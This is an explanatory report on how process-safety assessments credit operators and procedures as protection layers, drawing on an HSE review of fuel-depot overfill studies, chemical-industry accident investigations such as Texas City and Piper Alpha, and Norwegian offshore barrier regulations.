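0.0008 is the lowest error rate they consider possible. The second term in the brackets has little effect unless operators perform the response hundreds of times a year. With one practice a year, the expression in brackets is about 27.5, so the PFD is about 0.022 if every working condition is ideal and all the multipliers are 1.

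Conditions are seldom ideal. Slight fatigue, such as from shifts of more than eight hours, has a multiplier of 2. If the response needs coordination and the plant has no standard rules for spoken messages, the multiplier is 3. Together, the two multipliers raise the PFD to 0.13, which is above 0.1, so the response earns no credit.

| Practices a year | Ideal conditions | Slight fatigue and weak communication rules |
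|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.022 | 0.13 (no credit) |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.09 (credit of ten) |

A second drill each year would therefore restore the whole credit. That is a large gain for about 15 minutes of each operator's time, and the estimate depends on an exponent and two multipliers that nobody has measured at the depot.

Bridges and colleagues describe both multipliers as normal for the process industry, along with a multiplier of 20 for procedures that are no more than 75% accurate. Applying all three to a response practiced once a year gives a probability of 2.6, which is impossible. The formula is more useful for showing a manager which conditions to fix than for deciding whether a response passes at 0.09 or fails at 0.13. Bridges and colleagues think drilling the response is probably better than doing the calculation, since it takes about as long.

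### Ninety-eight drills without a failure

Three chemical companies, in the United States, Canada and Malaysia, tested how operators respond to alarms. A supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm and timed the response. The tests covered all shifts and mostly came with little warning. Operators passed all 98 tests, and for each alarm the average response took less than half the time allowed. The longest average response was 7 minutes, against a limit of 15.

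A run of clean tests does not prove that the failure rate is zero. Operators who failed 22% of the time would still get through 12 tests without a failure about once in 20 attempts, so 12 clean tests leave a 95% upper bound of about 22% on the failure rate. No single alarm in the study had more than 12 clean tests, and it takes 29 to bring the bound below 10%. The bounds in this table are calculated from the companies' counts.

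| Site | Alarms | Tests | Failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 | 18 | 0 | 15% |
| Canada | 4 | 20 | 0 | 14% |
| Malaysia | 6 | 60 | 0 | 5% |
| All three | 12 | 98 | 0 | 3% |

The 3% figure is valid only if all 98 tests measured the same thing. Operators at three companies would have to be equally reliable, and a high level in an ammonia column would have to be as easy to deal with as low gas pressure at a compressor's seals. The sites justify some of the pooling by saying that operators responded in the same way to different alarms. But an average can still hide one alarm that operators often fail to handle. Each Canadian alarm was tested only five times, and a response that fails 30% of the time would pass all five tests about one time in six.

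Real emergencies are also more stressful than drills, so Bridges and colleagues suggest doubling the observed error rate. This raises the Malaysian bound to just under 10%, so that site's data still support a PFD of 0.1 if its six alarms are alike. Neither of the other sites' data do so alone. With the doubled rate, a single alarm would need 59 tests without an error to support that PFD. A plant with 20 operators who each practise the response once a year would collect that many tests in three years.

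More importantly, the drills did not test whether operators notice the alarm, because the card alerted them to it and removed any doubt about which alarm mattered. The results are good evidence that trained operators can carry out a known response in time, but they provide little evidence of how often the complete layer works.

Testing every operator's response to every alarm can take relatively little time. Bridges and Clark imagine a plant with 20 operators and 130 alarms that need a response. Testing each of the 2,600 combinations once a year would take about 430 hours of staff time, or about 1% of the operators' working hours. If all the alarms were similar enough to pool, a random sample of 131 tests would be enough. But the pooled results would apply to every alarm, so four failures in the sample, allowing for stress, would remove the credit for all 130.

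### The case for giving no credit

Some companies refuse to credit any human response, partly because human error is hard to measure, as Bridges and Clark acknowledge. The drills partly address that objection, but they do not cover what happens when many alarms sound at once.

Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, by a former HSE inspector, describes the explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in July 1994. A lightning strike upset the plant, and for hours alarms sounded every two or three seconds. Operators missed the liquid building up in a vessel, which eventually overfilled. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms. Most of the plant's 2,040 alarms had "high" priority, so the important ones did not stand out. In those conditions, a decision time of five minutes gives little assurance that operators will respond correctly.

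Critical alarms are most likely to sound during upsets like this. *Use Alarm Management to Make Your Plant Safer*, a white paper from the consultancy exida, therefore uses a PFD of 0.2 for the operator in an example and adds that even this may be generous. Operators can also disagree about what an alarm calls for. In *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, Atkinson (2015) had 13 qualified operators rate the same 28 alarms in a plant simulator. Two said that one alarm required action, while five thought it was of little use. Atkinson attributes the disagreement to the questionnaire, but a plant whose operators disagree that much about a critical alarm shouldn't claim credit for their response to it.

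After Milford Haven, HSE recommended that a plant's ultimate safety should not rely on an operator's response to a control-system alarm. This rules out using an alarm as the last defence, but is compatible with a credit of ten for an alarm backed by a trip.

Bridges and colleagues reply that equipment fails too, and that an operator, unlike a simple trip, can recognise a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown. Avoiding needless shutdowns helps safety as well as production, because every shutdown leads to a start-up, and about half of the industry's major accidents happen during start-ups. However, an operator can also mistake a real alarm for a false one and dismiss it.

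This reply also conflicts somewhat with the conditions for credit. A simpler, more fixed response is easier to test and can earn more credit, but it leaves the operator less room for judgement. If the response never varies, an automatic trip could perform it. The reply is therefore strongest for complicated plants where a false trip is costly and operators have plenty of time to check.

At the depot a false trip only interrupts a delivery, so the main reason to rely on a person there is cost. Without credit for the alarm, the estimate for a failed gauge is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001 overflows a year, and the depot would need a second independent trip as good as the first to reach its target of 0.00001. With the credit, a second trip with a PFD of 0.1 would be enough. If the depot can afford the better trip, it should buy it. It should also keep drilling the alarm response, which is easy to leave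 out of the training budget when the alarm earns no credit.

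## How industrial studies give procedures and people too much credit

Assessors do not always follow the rules on crediting people. The most detailed published evidence is *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009), HSE research report RR716. After the Buncefield explosion, British fuel depots sent HSE their LOPA studies of tank overfill. The three reviewers, from HSE's Health and Safety Laboratory, tabulated the figures from 15 studies and examined seven in detail. They had only the paperwork and warn that some of their comments may therefore be wrong.

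These depots relied heavily on people. In 11 of the 15 studies, both protections were alarms that somebody had to answer, and only four included an automatic trip. In every study, several of the figures depended mostly on assumptions about people. None of the assessors explained how they had identified the causes of an overfill, and only one tested how much the result depended on an uncertain input.

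The frequencies of the causes of an overfill add up to about 0.0002 a year for Company A's ethanol tanks and nearly 12 a year for Company B's petrol tank. Company B filled its tank about 14 times as often, but after adjusting for that, the figures still differ by a factor of more than 3,000. Part of the remaining difference comes from the method of calculation, because Company A's assessors had already reduced their frequencies to account for several checks by other people.

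### Company G's credit for training

Company G stored a liquid similar to petrol in two tanks, which it filled by pipeline from its main plant. Its assessors multiplied these figures.

| Step | Value | Running result, per year |
|---|---|---|
| All causes of overfill | 0.95 a year | 0.95 |
| Ignition | 0.4 | 0.38 |
| Somebody in the hazard area | 1.0 | 0.38 |
| Staff training and familiarisation | 0.2 | 0.076 |
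| Fire alarm and emergency procedures | 0.5 | 0.038 |
| Manual emergency shutdown | 0.4 | 0.015 |
| Operator response to the gauge's alarm | 0.3 | 0.0046 |
| Automatic valve trip | 0.42 | 0.0019 |

Chambers and colleagues reject two factors, one for training and one for the fire alarm and emergency procedures, because LOPA does not allow credit for either. Removing them raises the estimated frequency tenfold, from about once in 500 years to once in 50. The company had given these two factors about four times as much credit as its automatic trip.

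The reviewers also thought the company's figure of 0.05 a year for an operator failing to monitor the tank was too low. The company had chosen it because the operator was not under stress. They wanted more justification for the ignition figure, since the zones where the company controlled ignition sources typically extend only a few metres from the tanks. They could not see how the gauge's alarm earned credit when the causes already included failures of the gauge, its level instrument and the operator watching it. However, they thought 0.5 gauge failures a year was overly cautious.

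They did not recalculate the result, so the last two rows here are only an illustration. Each row keeps the corrections above it.

| Correction | Result, per year |
|---|---|
| As submitted | 0.0019 |
| No credit for training, fire alarm or emergency procedures | 0.019 |
| No credit for the alarm if the operator, gauge or level instrument is the cause | 0.054 |
| Gauge failures reduced from 0.5 to 0.1 a year | 0.028 |

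The correction in the company's favour halves the result, but it is still about 14 times the submitted figure. The company eventually chose a SIL 2 trip, which the reviewers considered reasonable.

### Values copied from a table

The most common fault in the 15 studies was copying figures from the international standard on trips without justifying them. The standard only suggests ranges, and human error rates depend heavily on the site. Company F's assessors took a figure of 0.04 a year from the standard's entry for human error that causes a release and used it for three different mistakes: failing to close a valve, lining up the wrong tank and miscalculating the room left.

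Company B's assessors had analysed their operators' tasks with HEART, but they took some error probabilities from a worked example in industry guidance. The figures in that example were made up to demonstrate the method.

A copied value can still be about right. Company E's records implied that operators opened the wrong valve 0.76 times a year in about 960 transfers, or roughly once in 1,300. That is close to the 0.001 that Companies A and D copied for a similar mistake. The match may be luck, since Company E was moving petrol between its own tanks and extrapolated the number of transfers from one month, though it could show where its figure came from.

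### One task split into several

Companies A and D made the error worse by multiplying the copied values together, as if the errors were independent. Company A's assessors gave a 0.001 chance that an outside inspector would dip the tank wrongly, and another 0.001 that the operator would then fail to catch the problem from the gauge. Multiplying these gives one undetected error in a million transfers. THERP's formula for moderate dependence would give about one in 7,000.

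Company B's HEART analysis put the chance of miscalculating the remaining space at 0.048, or about one in 21. The reviewers suspected that Company B's error rates were too pessimistic, but the two companies' figures for similar tasks differ by a factor of 48,000.

Company D's assessors went furthest. They estimated how often a ship with too much fuel on board would overfill a tank:

4 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.75 × 0.001 × 1/9 ≈ 0.000000003 a year

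The 4 is the number of ship deliveries a year. The next two factors are the chances that a third party fails to check the ship's load and that the ship's documents are wrong. The 0.75 and the last 0.001 are for two people who monitor the filling, and the 1/9 is the chance that a given tank is the one affected. The result is about one overfill in 300 million years.

Chambers and colleagues point out that both people monitoring the filling may rely on the same gauge. The first alarm also relies on that gauge, but the assessors credited it separately. Chambers and colleagues also object to the 1/9, because if the calculation covers only one tank, the company should have made its risk target stricter to match, and it had not.

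### The same operator as cause and protection

At Company C, the staff who set up a transfer also monitored it and responded to the alarms. The assessors gave no credit for the monitoring, but they gave the alarm response a credit of ten because an alarm offers a second chance to notice a mistake. This reasoning has some merit, since an alarm gives the operator new information. But under the work-group rule that LOPA's originators apply, the response gets no credit when a mistake by the same staff started the sequence.

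At Company E, one control-room operator responded to both the gauge's alarm and the independent high-high alarm. The assessors multiplied failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.085 to get 0.0085. The reviewers would give no credit for one alarm and accept a failure probability no lower than 0.1 for the other, which raises the calculated risk about twelvefold.

Shared hardware caused the same problem at Company B, where both alarms appeared to pass through one programmable controller, so a single fault could disable both. Using more realistic values for the protections and conditional modifiers, the reviewers calculated a risk about 20 times the company's figure.

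### Modifiers and the target

Assessors also counted the same circumstance more than once among the conditional modifiers. Company A's assessors put the chance that somebody was in the affected area at 0.1. They then applied another 0.1 for the chance of a fatal injury, because few people worked on the site. The second figure should be the chance that a person already in the area dies, which does not depend on how many people work there.

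Company B's assessors put the chance that nobody would notice an overflow in time at 0.019. An operator walked round the site every two hours, so would miss a spill in its first half hour about 75% of the time. The rest of the credit was for two detectors that the company had not yet installed. Without them, the assessors should have used 0.75, which is about 40 times as high.

Bridges and colleagues partly blame overly strict risk targets for the practice, but the reviewers do not accuse anyone of adding factors to reach a target. A depot that misses its target by a factor of ten can pay for a better trip or find another factor of 0.1 to include in the calculation, which costs nothing.

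Despite the faulty arithmetic, assessors in 11 of the 15 studies recommended a new or better trip, usually one that would close the filling valve automatically. Chambers and colleagues approved of these recommendations, given how unreliable the numbers were.

### Practice since the review

Colin Chambers later joined the group that assessed all the LOPA studies British fuel depots produced after Buncefield. In a conference talk, *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, Chambers (2016) still describes companies' claims for human reliability as optimistic. The people making these claims rarely did a task analysis, a step-by-step study of what the operator does. Some had worked only at a desk and did not know how operators did the job. Claims often credited an operator with noticing the hazard without showing that the operator could stop it.

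HSE refuses credit if the operator relies on the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm display, has other demands on their time, or must use another protection's shut-off equipment. The last condition is easy to overlook. In an example from *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020), a field operator independently checks the tank level and, if it is too high, stops the filling by setting off the high-high trip. The example gives the check and the trip a credit of ten each, but under HSE's rule the check should get none because it needs the trip to work.

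The example is mainly meant to show that assessors underestimate the protection needed when they consider each cause of an overfill separately. None of its five causes alone would require more than an additional SIL 1 trip, but together they require SIL 2. Three of the five are human errors, each with a probability of 0.005 per filling at 50 fillings a year, and these make up about 82% of the calculated risk. An assessor who looks only at the worst cause therefore leaves out most of the human error. Removing the credit for the operator's check would raise the requirement to SIL 3.

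The consultant King (2015) warns in a conference paper, *LOPA*, that layer of protection analysis looks simple and can give a "false sense of security". In 2026, most of the companies that Bridges and colleagues deal with were still not testing alarm responses.

Such companies are unlikely to discover the problem from their own records. Bridges and colleagues expect 20 to 100 reported near misses for every loss, but they estimate that the industry reports only about two. If operators miss one alarm in five and the trip stops the filling each time, a site that doesn't report these events can keep claiming a failure probability of 0.1 for the operators' response.

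### The complaint that industry overestimates risk

LOPA's originators complain that companies overestimate risk and buy unnecessary safety systems. Many of their examples concern the consequences of a failure. Some assessors assume that a vessel will burst as soon as its pressure passes the relief valve's setting, though the manufacturer will have tested it at 130% or 150% of that pressure. Bridges and colleagues would not expect it to rupture below 300% or 400% of its maximum working pressure. Other assessors assume that a pipe will break completely if it gets colder than its design allows, though it may do so in only one case in 50 or 100. Some also ask how reliable a new trip must be before asking whether the plant needs one.

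An error by a factor of 50 or 100 is larger than the credit Company G took for training and emergency procedures, and is in the opposite direction. *More LOPA Misapplied*, another conference paper, repeats a warning that misusing LOPA can leave a plant with either too much instrumentation and needless shutdowns or too little protection.

Both complaints can be true, because they concern different parts of the calculation. An assessor who exaggerates both the severity of an explosion and the benefit of training may still arrive at a sensible estimate of the overall risk. Chambers rightly does not accept this as a defence. If the plant later corrects only the severity, it will conclude that it can remove a trip it needs.

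Fuel depot operators also have little reason to assume that their assessors err on the side of caution. Bridges and colleagues themselves say that assessors would have underestimated the danger of an overfilled petrol tank. Before Buncefield, most assessors would have expected a fire in the bund rather than a large explosion.

There seems to be no representative measure of how often plants give people too much credit today. RR716 covers 15 studies of one kind of accident in one country, all from 2009 or earlier. Chambers's talk draws on a whole sector, and Bridges and colleagues draw on work with hundreds of clients, but neither gives counts, and Bridges's clients may not be typical. A regulator could start by sampling studies at random and asking each site for the test records behind every human response it credits.

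## Major accidents in which a procedure was the main barrier

A site can claim too much credit for its procedures for years before an accident reveals the error. The best public record of such an accident is usually the official investigation report. In the United States, this often comes from the Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that makes recommendations but cannot issue fines or regulations.

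### An air hose that defeated an interlock

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007) covers an explosion that killed five workers at Formosa Plastics' factory in Illiopolis, Illinois, on 23 April 2004. The factory made PVC by heating vinyl chloride, a highly flammable chemical, under pressure in large reactors. After each batch, an operator washed the empty reactor and opened a valve at the bottom to drain the dirty water.

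Opening that valve on a working reactor would release vinyl chloride inside the building, so an interlock kept it shut whenever the reactor pressure exceeded 10 pounds per square inch (psi). But operators sometimes had to open the valve under pressure in an emergency, because the plan for an overheating reactor was to connect it to an empty one. Borden Chemical, the previous owner, had added an air hose with quick-connect fittings that could open the valve despite the interlock. A written rule required a supervisor to authorise use of the hose, but not to be present.

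On the night of the explosion, an operator was cleaning reactor D306. Reactor D310, which stood in the same position in another group of four, was in the middle of a batch at about 70 psi. Investigators later found D310's bottom valve open and the emergency hose connected. The operator died in the explosion, so they had to reconstruct his actions. They concluded that he had probably gone to D310 by mistake, assumed its valve was faulty when it would not open, and used the hose to drain what he thought was water. The shift supervisor said the operator had not asked for permission.

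The interlock worked until the operator bypassed it. The rule requiring permission for a bypass failed because of the same mistake that had led him to the wrong reactor. He thought the reactor held only water, so he had little reason to think he needed permission.

The operator would also have had to climb the stairs to ask whether the reactor was running, because the control panels on the lower floor showed valve positions but not reactor status, and operators there did not normally carry radios. When Formosa bought the plant in 2002, it also removed the group leaders who used to help operators in each area, leaving one shift supervisor for the whole plant.

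Both owners had received warnings. In 1992, a hazard study recommended having a supervisor witness every interlock bypass and replacing the hose system with one that needed a supervisor's key. Borden did neither. A second study, in 1999, discussed an earlier case in which somebody had transferred the contents of a working reactor by mistake, but the team accepted the interlock, procedures and training as adequate.

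In June 2003, an operator at Formosa's plant in Baton Rouge drained the wrong reactor and released about 8,000 pounds of vinyl chloride, which did not ignite. Managers at Illiopolis took no action because Baton Rouge had no interlock on its valve and they thought the two operations were too different. In February 2004, an operator there used the hose without permission and transferred the contents of a working reactor. Formosa retrained its operators on the rule and set a deadline of 1 April for redesigning the bypass. Staff met several times but could not agree on a design, and the plant exploded 22 days after the deadline.

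The U.S. Chemical Safety Board considered how layer of protection analysis (LOPA) would have treated these safeguards. The interlock would probably have earned no credit, because the bypass was easy to use, poorly controlled and left no trace. The rule would have earned none either, because it was a procedure. That left no credited safeguard against a release that could destroy the building. A gas alarm and a water-spray system were also in place, but the spray did not come on, and investigators thought it would probably not have prevented the explosion even if it had.

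The Board recommended that Formosa assess its high-risk hazards with LOPA, design its processes to make human error less likely and less harmful, and set site-wide rules for bypassing interlocks. It thought such rules, combined with physical control over the hoses, would probably have prevented the explosion. The recommendation combines a better procedure with better hardware because the plant still needed a way to open the valve in an emergency.

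A lock can fail in much the same way, as one did at Formosa's Delaware City plant in May 2005. The plant had chained each reactor's bottom valve shut with two locks. The cleaning operator held one key and the control-room operator held the other, so that two people would have to agree before anyone opened a valve. But to keep the control room staffed, company policy was for the control-room operator to hand over the second key without leaving the room. The cleaning operator took both keys to the wrong reactor and released about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride. Both operators had apparently followed the policy, which left nobody to check that the cleaning operator was at the right reactor.

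### Nineteen start-ups at Texas City

At BP's Texas City refinery, the distillation tower that flooded in 2005 had no automatic shutdown for a high liquid level. Under the start-up procedure, operators were to fill the bottom of the tower until the level gauge read 50%, about 6.5 feet, and then let an automatic valve send liquid on to storage. The gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom of the 170-foot tower. If the level rose above that span, operators could not readily tell how much liquid was in the tower.

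According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the night shift filled the tower past the top of the gauge's range. One high-level alarm sounded, but a second, separate alarm failed. The next morning, after a confused exchange about where the liquid should go, the day shift resumed pumping with the outlet valve closed and continued for more than three hours without removing any liquid. Shortly after 1 p.m., the gauge showed 7.9 feet and falling, while the real level was 158 feet.

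The hardware backup to the procedure was a set of relief valves, which opened as the pressure rose but discharged into a drum whose vent stack was open to the air. The drum overfilled, and liquid shot out of the stack. A flare system would have collected the liquid and burned the vapour. In 2002, engineers building a flare line for a neighbouring unit had asked whether to make it large enough to serve this one too, but BP chose the smaller line, which saved $150,000.

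Staff had also signed for checks that nobody had completed, which made the start-up look more controlled on paper than it was. A supervisor told technicians there was no time to finish testing the alarms, then initialled the procedure to say the tests were done. On a supervisor's instructions, a trainee signed that staffing was adequate.

Investigators recovered computer records of all 19 start-ups of this part of the unit between April 2000 and the day of the explosion. The accident is unusually informative because these records include start-ups that ended safely.

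| What the records show | Start-ups, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Liquid rose above the range of the level gauge | 15 |
| Liquid stayed above that range for more than an hour | 8 |
| Pressure exceeded the alarm setting | 14 |
| Level and pressure both stayed within limits | 1 |

Operators overfilled the tower to protect the furnace that heated the liquid. The liquid level swung widely in most start-ups, and the furnace could be damaged if the level fell too low. The procedure did not explain how to handle the swings, and nobody investigated any of the earlier start-ups. Managers still certified the procedure as up to date each year, while allowing operators to write "not applicable" beside steps and continue by other methods.

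*BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2006) reports that two of the four critical factors BP's investigation identified were the design of the vent stack and the start-up procedures, including how staff applied their knowledge and skills. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP stressed that following the procedures would have prevented the explosion. That is probably true, because the procedure called for liquid to leave the tower. But staff had departed from the filling instruction in about four out of five start-ups, so the instruction could not serve as a barrier against overfilling.

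The Board cited a Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) ranking that puts procedures last for reliability. It recommended that BP fit towers with several level indicators and suitable automatic controls. It also asked for procedures that matched real conditions, repairs to faulty equipment before start-up, and an extra control-room operator and experienced supervision during start-ups. Most of these recommendations are administrative controls, which suggests the Board did not expect automation to make procedures less important.

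The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's digest *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) connects the accident with a later fatal naphtha release and fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio. The digest repeats the lessons of the Board's earlier investigation, so it is not separate evidence for them.

### Two permits for one pump

Explosions and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea about 110 miles from Aberdeen, on 6 July 1988. AIChE's *Piper Alpha case history*, a summary of the public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen, records that 165 of the 226 people on board died, as did two rescuers.

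The platform controlled maintenance through permits to work, forms that authorise a job and record which equipment is out of use. The system was supposed to stop anyone from restarting equipment that was not ready, even after a change of shift, when the people who had done the work were no longer there to ask.

Two pumps handled condensate, a flammable liquid made up mainly of propane. Normally one ran while the other was on standby. That day, workers had isolated pump A for an overhaul and removed its relief valve for recertification, covering the open pipe with a blind flange (a metal plate). The pump and the valve had separate permits (Macleod and Richardson, *Piper Alpha*, 2018). The overhaul had not yet begun, so anyone who knew only about that job could reasonably think that pump A was still usable (Loss Prevention Bulletin, 2018).

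Pump B stopped at about 9.45 p.m., and the night shift tried to start pump A, apparently without knowing that its relief valve was missing. SPE's *Process Safety* notes that the relief valves were in a different part of the platform from the pumps, so the workers could not easily see the gap. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha*, the inquiry's most likely explanation was that as little as 30 kg of condensate escaped in 30 seconds through a flange that nobody had properly secured. Little physical evidence survived and all the platform's senior managers died, so the explanation rests heavily on witnesses and on ruling out less likely causes.

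The night shift needed to know the state of pump A, but each of the two permits covered only one job, so someone who saw just one could be misled even if it was correct. Linking the permits, or listing every open job on the pump in one place, would have addressed this. A leak test of the blind flange might have prevented the first explosion even without changes to the permits.

Hardware that should have limited the fire also depended on a procedure. The platform's diesel fire pumps were switched to manual during diving, so they would not start automatically. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reports that this practice was unique to Piper Alpha and continued despite a recommendation to change it.

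Cullen's recommendations kept the permit system and tried to strengthen it. In Hansard's *Offshore installations*, a record of parliamentary answers, a minister said Cullen thought a single standard permit system for the whole industry was neither necessary nor practicable. Cullen wanted each operator to show, in a document called a safety case, that it had made adequate provision against pipeline hazards, but he did not call for every pipeline to have a seabed shut-off valve immediately. This leaves more room for judgement than a fixed preference for hardware.

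HSE (2005) later updated its permit guidance to reflect electronic systems. Software could block the release of a pump while any related permit was open. This would have helped on Piper Alpha, but only if somebody had entered the relief-valve job and linked it to pump A.

### A closed valve at Geismar and a test lever at Buncefield

In June 2013, a reboiler (a heat exchanger that supplies heat to a distillation tower) ruptured at Williams's plant in Geismar, Louisiana, killing two workers. The reboiler had no relief valve of its own and relied on an open path to the one on the tower. In 2001, the plant added isolation valves so that it could keep one of its two reboilers as a spare, but closing those valves also cut the spare off from the relief valve.

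Liquid propane collected in the spare reboiler over time. When a supervisor opened the valves that supplied it with hot water, the propane heated and expanded, and the vessel burst within minutes. A 2006 hazard study had suggested sealing valves in the relief path open, but the plant had not done so on the reboiler that failed.

The Chemical Safety Board explicitly used the hierarchy of controls in its 2016 report on Geismar. It classed the seals as a low-ranking administrative control and considered a relief valve on each reboiler a stronger safeguard. Williams installed such valves after the accident. The earlier company counts of wrongly closed isolation valves support this choice better than the hierarchy does, because they measure how often arrangements like the seals fail. The plant's original design, used until 2001, was simpler still because it had no isolation valve.

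The tank at Buncefield did have an automatic trip. On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing into the tank from a pipeline when the level gauge stuck at about two-thirds full, so the gauge's alarms could not sound. The last protection was an independent high-level switch, which should have raised an alarm and shut off the flow. It didn't operate, and the tank overflowed for more than 20 minutes before the vapour exploded early the next morning. More than 40 people were injured, but nobody died.

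Technicians tested the switch by moving a lever, which a padlock was supposed to hold in its working position afterwards. Staff had not fitted the padlock, apparently because they thought it was only to prevent tampering. Without it, the lever could rest in a position that disabled the switch. The gauge had also stuck repeatedly in the previous few months, and the site had not found a lasting repair.

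The switch at Buncefield was an engineered control with an administrative part, because it depended on technicians knowing what the padlock was for. Nobody knew that the switch was disabled, so staff had no reason to take extra care. That is arguably worse than what happened at Illiopolis, where an operator deliberately bypassed a working interlock.

After Buncefield, investigators called for automatic overfill protection that is separate from the level gauge and regularly tested. The depot's switch was already automatic and separate, so the advice on testing matters more for this accident, provided that the test ends with a check that the switch is back in service. A test lever that returned to its working position by itself would have been better than relying on that check.

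### What accident reports leave out

These investigations are good evidence of how procedures fail, but a poor basis for estimating how often they fail, because when a procedure works there is no accident to investigate.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 hazards rely mainly on procedures and 100 on automatic trips, and that 1% of each group lead to an explosion in a given decade. Investigators would write ten reports about procedures and one about a trip. A reader of all 11 might conclude that procedures are far less reliable, although both groups failed at the same rate.

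The Illiopolis report lists older studies with the same weakness. One attributes 80% to 90% of chemical-industry accidents to human error. Another attributes 58% of refinery fires to human error, but its breakdown includes poor design, unsuitable materials and bad management as well as operating mistakes. If the breakdown covers only the fires attributed to human error, operating mistakes caused about 6% of all refinery fires. Neither figure measures how often people did the same tasks correctly.

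Operators can follow a procedure correctly almost every time and still have an accident. Suppose each of Formosa's 24 reactors at Illiopolis needed cleaning once a day, or about 8,800 cleanings a year. If operators went to the wrong reactor once in 1,000 cleanings, they would do so about nine times a year. If they used the air hose to override the interlock on one of those nine occasions, the plant would drain a working reactor every year, even though operators had gone to the right one 99.9% of the time. The interlock would stop the other eight mistakes, so they would leave no record.

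Nobody knows how often operators at Illiopolis made unauthorised bypasses, because using the hose left no trace. A cheap numbered seal on the hose's connector, checked each shift, would have shown managers how often it was used. That count would have been more useful than another accident report because it would have included the bypasses that didn't lead to an accident.

The Texas City records come closest to this kind of count. In 14 of the 18 start-ups before the accident, liquid rose above the gauge's range and nothing exploded. Those 14 safe outcomes are statistically compatible with an explosion risk of up to about 19% each time, even if all the start-ups were alike, but operators could easily have taken them as proof that the practice was safe. The records also come from a unit that investigators examined because it exploded, so departures from procedure may have been more frequent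 there than at other refineries.

According to Oil & Gas Journal, Cullen found that Piper Alpha's managers had taken the absence of reported problems as a sign that the permit system was working. But managers would also have received no reports of problems if nobody had been checking.

Citing these reports in support of the hierarchy also risks circular reasoning. In the Texas City and Geismar investigations, the Chemical Safety Board judged safeguards by rankings that already put procedures at or near the bottom. When the Board called a procedure weak, it was partly applying the ranking, so its judgment is not an independent test of the ranking.

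The accidents do support a narrower conclusion that does not depend on failure rates. A rule meant to stop an accident is not an independent protection if one mistaken belief can both start the accident and lead someone to ignore the rule. The operator at Illiopolis had such a belief, and the crew on Piper Alpha probably did too. A site can look for this weakness before an accident by asking what an operator who was mistaken about the state of the plant would do next.

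## Performance requirements for people and organisations in Norwegian offshore regulation

Norwegian offshore rules count people as parts of a barrier if the company states what they must achieve and can check that they achieve it. This duty comes from Section 5 of the Management Regulations, which the regulator, Havtil (formerly the Petroleum Safety Authority, PSA), publishes with a guideline as *§ 5 Barriers*. The text of Section 5 has not changed since 1 January 2015.

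Companies must have barriers that can identify dangerous conditions, make accidents less likely to start or develop, and limit the harm. Where they need more than one, the barriers must be independent enough that a single fault doesn't disable several important ones. Staff must know which barriers exist, what performance the company requires of them and which are impaired. The company must repair an impaired barrier or compensate for it.

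PSA's *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2017) is a memorandum that explains the rule without adding to it. It reserves the word "barrier" for extra protection when something has already gone wrong, because almost anything helpful, including training and audits, could be said to make accidents less likely. OSHA's staff draw a similar distinction between a control, such as the depot's filling procedure, and a safeguard, such as the response to its high alarm.

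Other things being equal, the regulator, PSA, still prefers passive barriers to active ones, and automatic barriers to those that need somebody to act. But it wants companies to compare people and equipment for each situation. Equipment can process many signals quickly and carry out fixed actions, while people are better at recognising a combination of events that nobody planned for.

### Isolating a gas leak

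A barrier function is the job a barrier does, such as isolating a gas leak. The regulations divide the elements that perform it into three kinds:

- Technical elements are equipment and systems, such as gas detectors and valves.
- Organisational elements are people with defined roles and specific competence, such as a control-room operator.
- Operational elements are the actions those people must perform, such as pressing the shutdown button.

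PSA's short version is "who does what with which equipment".

On many installations, gas detection shuts down production automatically. Suppose that on an older platform an operator has to press a button instead to close the valves at each end of the leaking section. The requirements below are adapted from examples in *Guidance for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (Hauge and Øien, 2016), a report from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF.

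| Element | Requirement | How the company checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Gas detector (technical) | Responds to gas within 4 seconds | Functional tests |
| Shutdown valves (technical) | Close within 30 seconds of the signal | Functional tests and records of real shutdowns |
| Starting the shutdown (operational) | Operator presses the button within 2 minutes of the alarm | Timed drills and records of real alarms |
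| Control-room operator (organisational) | An operator with a valid alarm-response course is always on duty, with a qualified substitute available | Duty rosters and competence records |

If every element only just meets its limit, the valves close after 154 seconds. At a hypothetical leak rate of one kilogram a second, about 150 kg of gas escapes before then, 120 kg of it while the operator is responding. An automatic shutdown would reduce the total to about 34 kg. Whether 150 kg is acceptable depends on how much gas that part of the platform can tolerate, so the company can't simply copy the two-minute response limit from another installation. The gas trapped between the closed valves also keeps leaking until somebody relieves the pressure, which is a separate function with its own requirements.

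The requirement for a valid course is the weakest in the table. PSA warns that attending a course isn't always enough and that the company must also assess the competence people have gained. A certificate is easy to check, but its holder may never have practised on the controls of the platform where they work.

### Today's roster and last year's drills

Showing that an element is working now requires different evidence from showing that it meets its requirement over time. Hauge and Øien point out that drills can test an operator's response time but can't show whether the barrier is available today, because the operator may be ill or the substitute's course may have lapsed.

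Some platforms show the current status of safety equipment on a screen. On the Goliat production vessel, each piece of safety equipment appears as green, yellow or red, based on fault alarms, deliberately blocked devices, and overdue repairs and tests. The panel initially covered only technical elements, and people and procedures were to be added later. Warnings about people would include a missing operator, a lapsed qualification or an overdue drill. Managers would then have to find a replacement, reduce production or otherwise compensate for the loss.

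Counting failed elements can give a misleading picture of risk. In an illustration by Hauge and Øien, the count falls over four months because technicians repair many minor failures, while a few critical failures raise the overall risk. Including people among the elements would make it harder to weigh failures against each other, because human activities are difficult to represent in a risk model.

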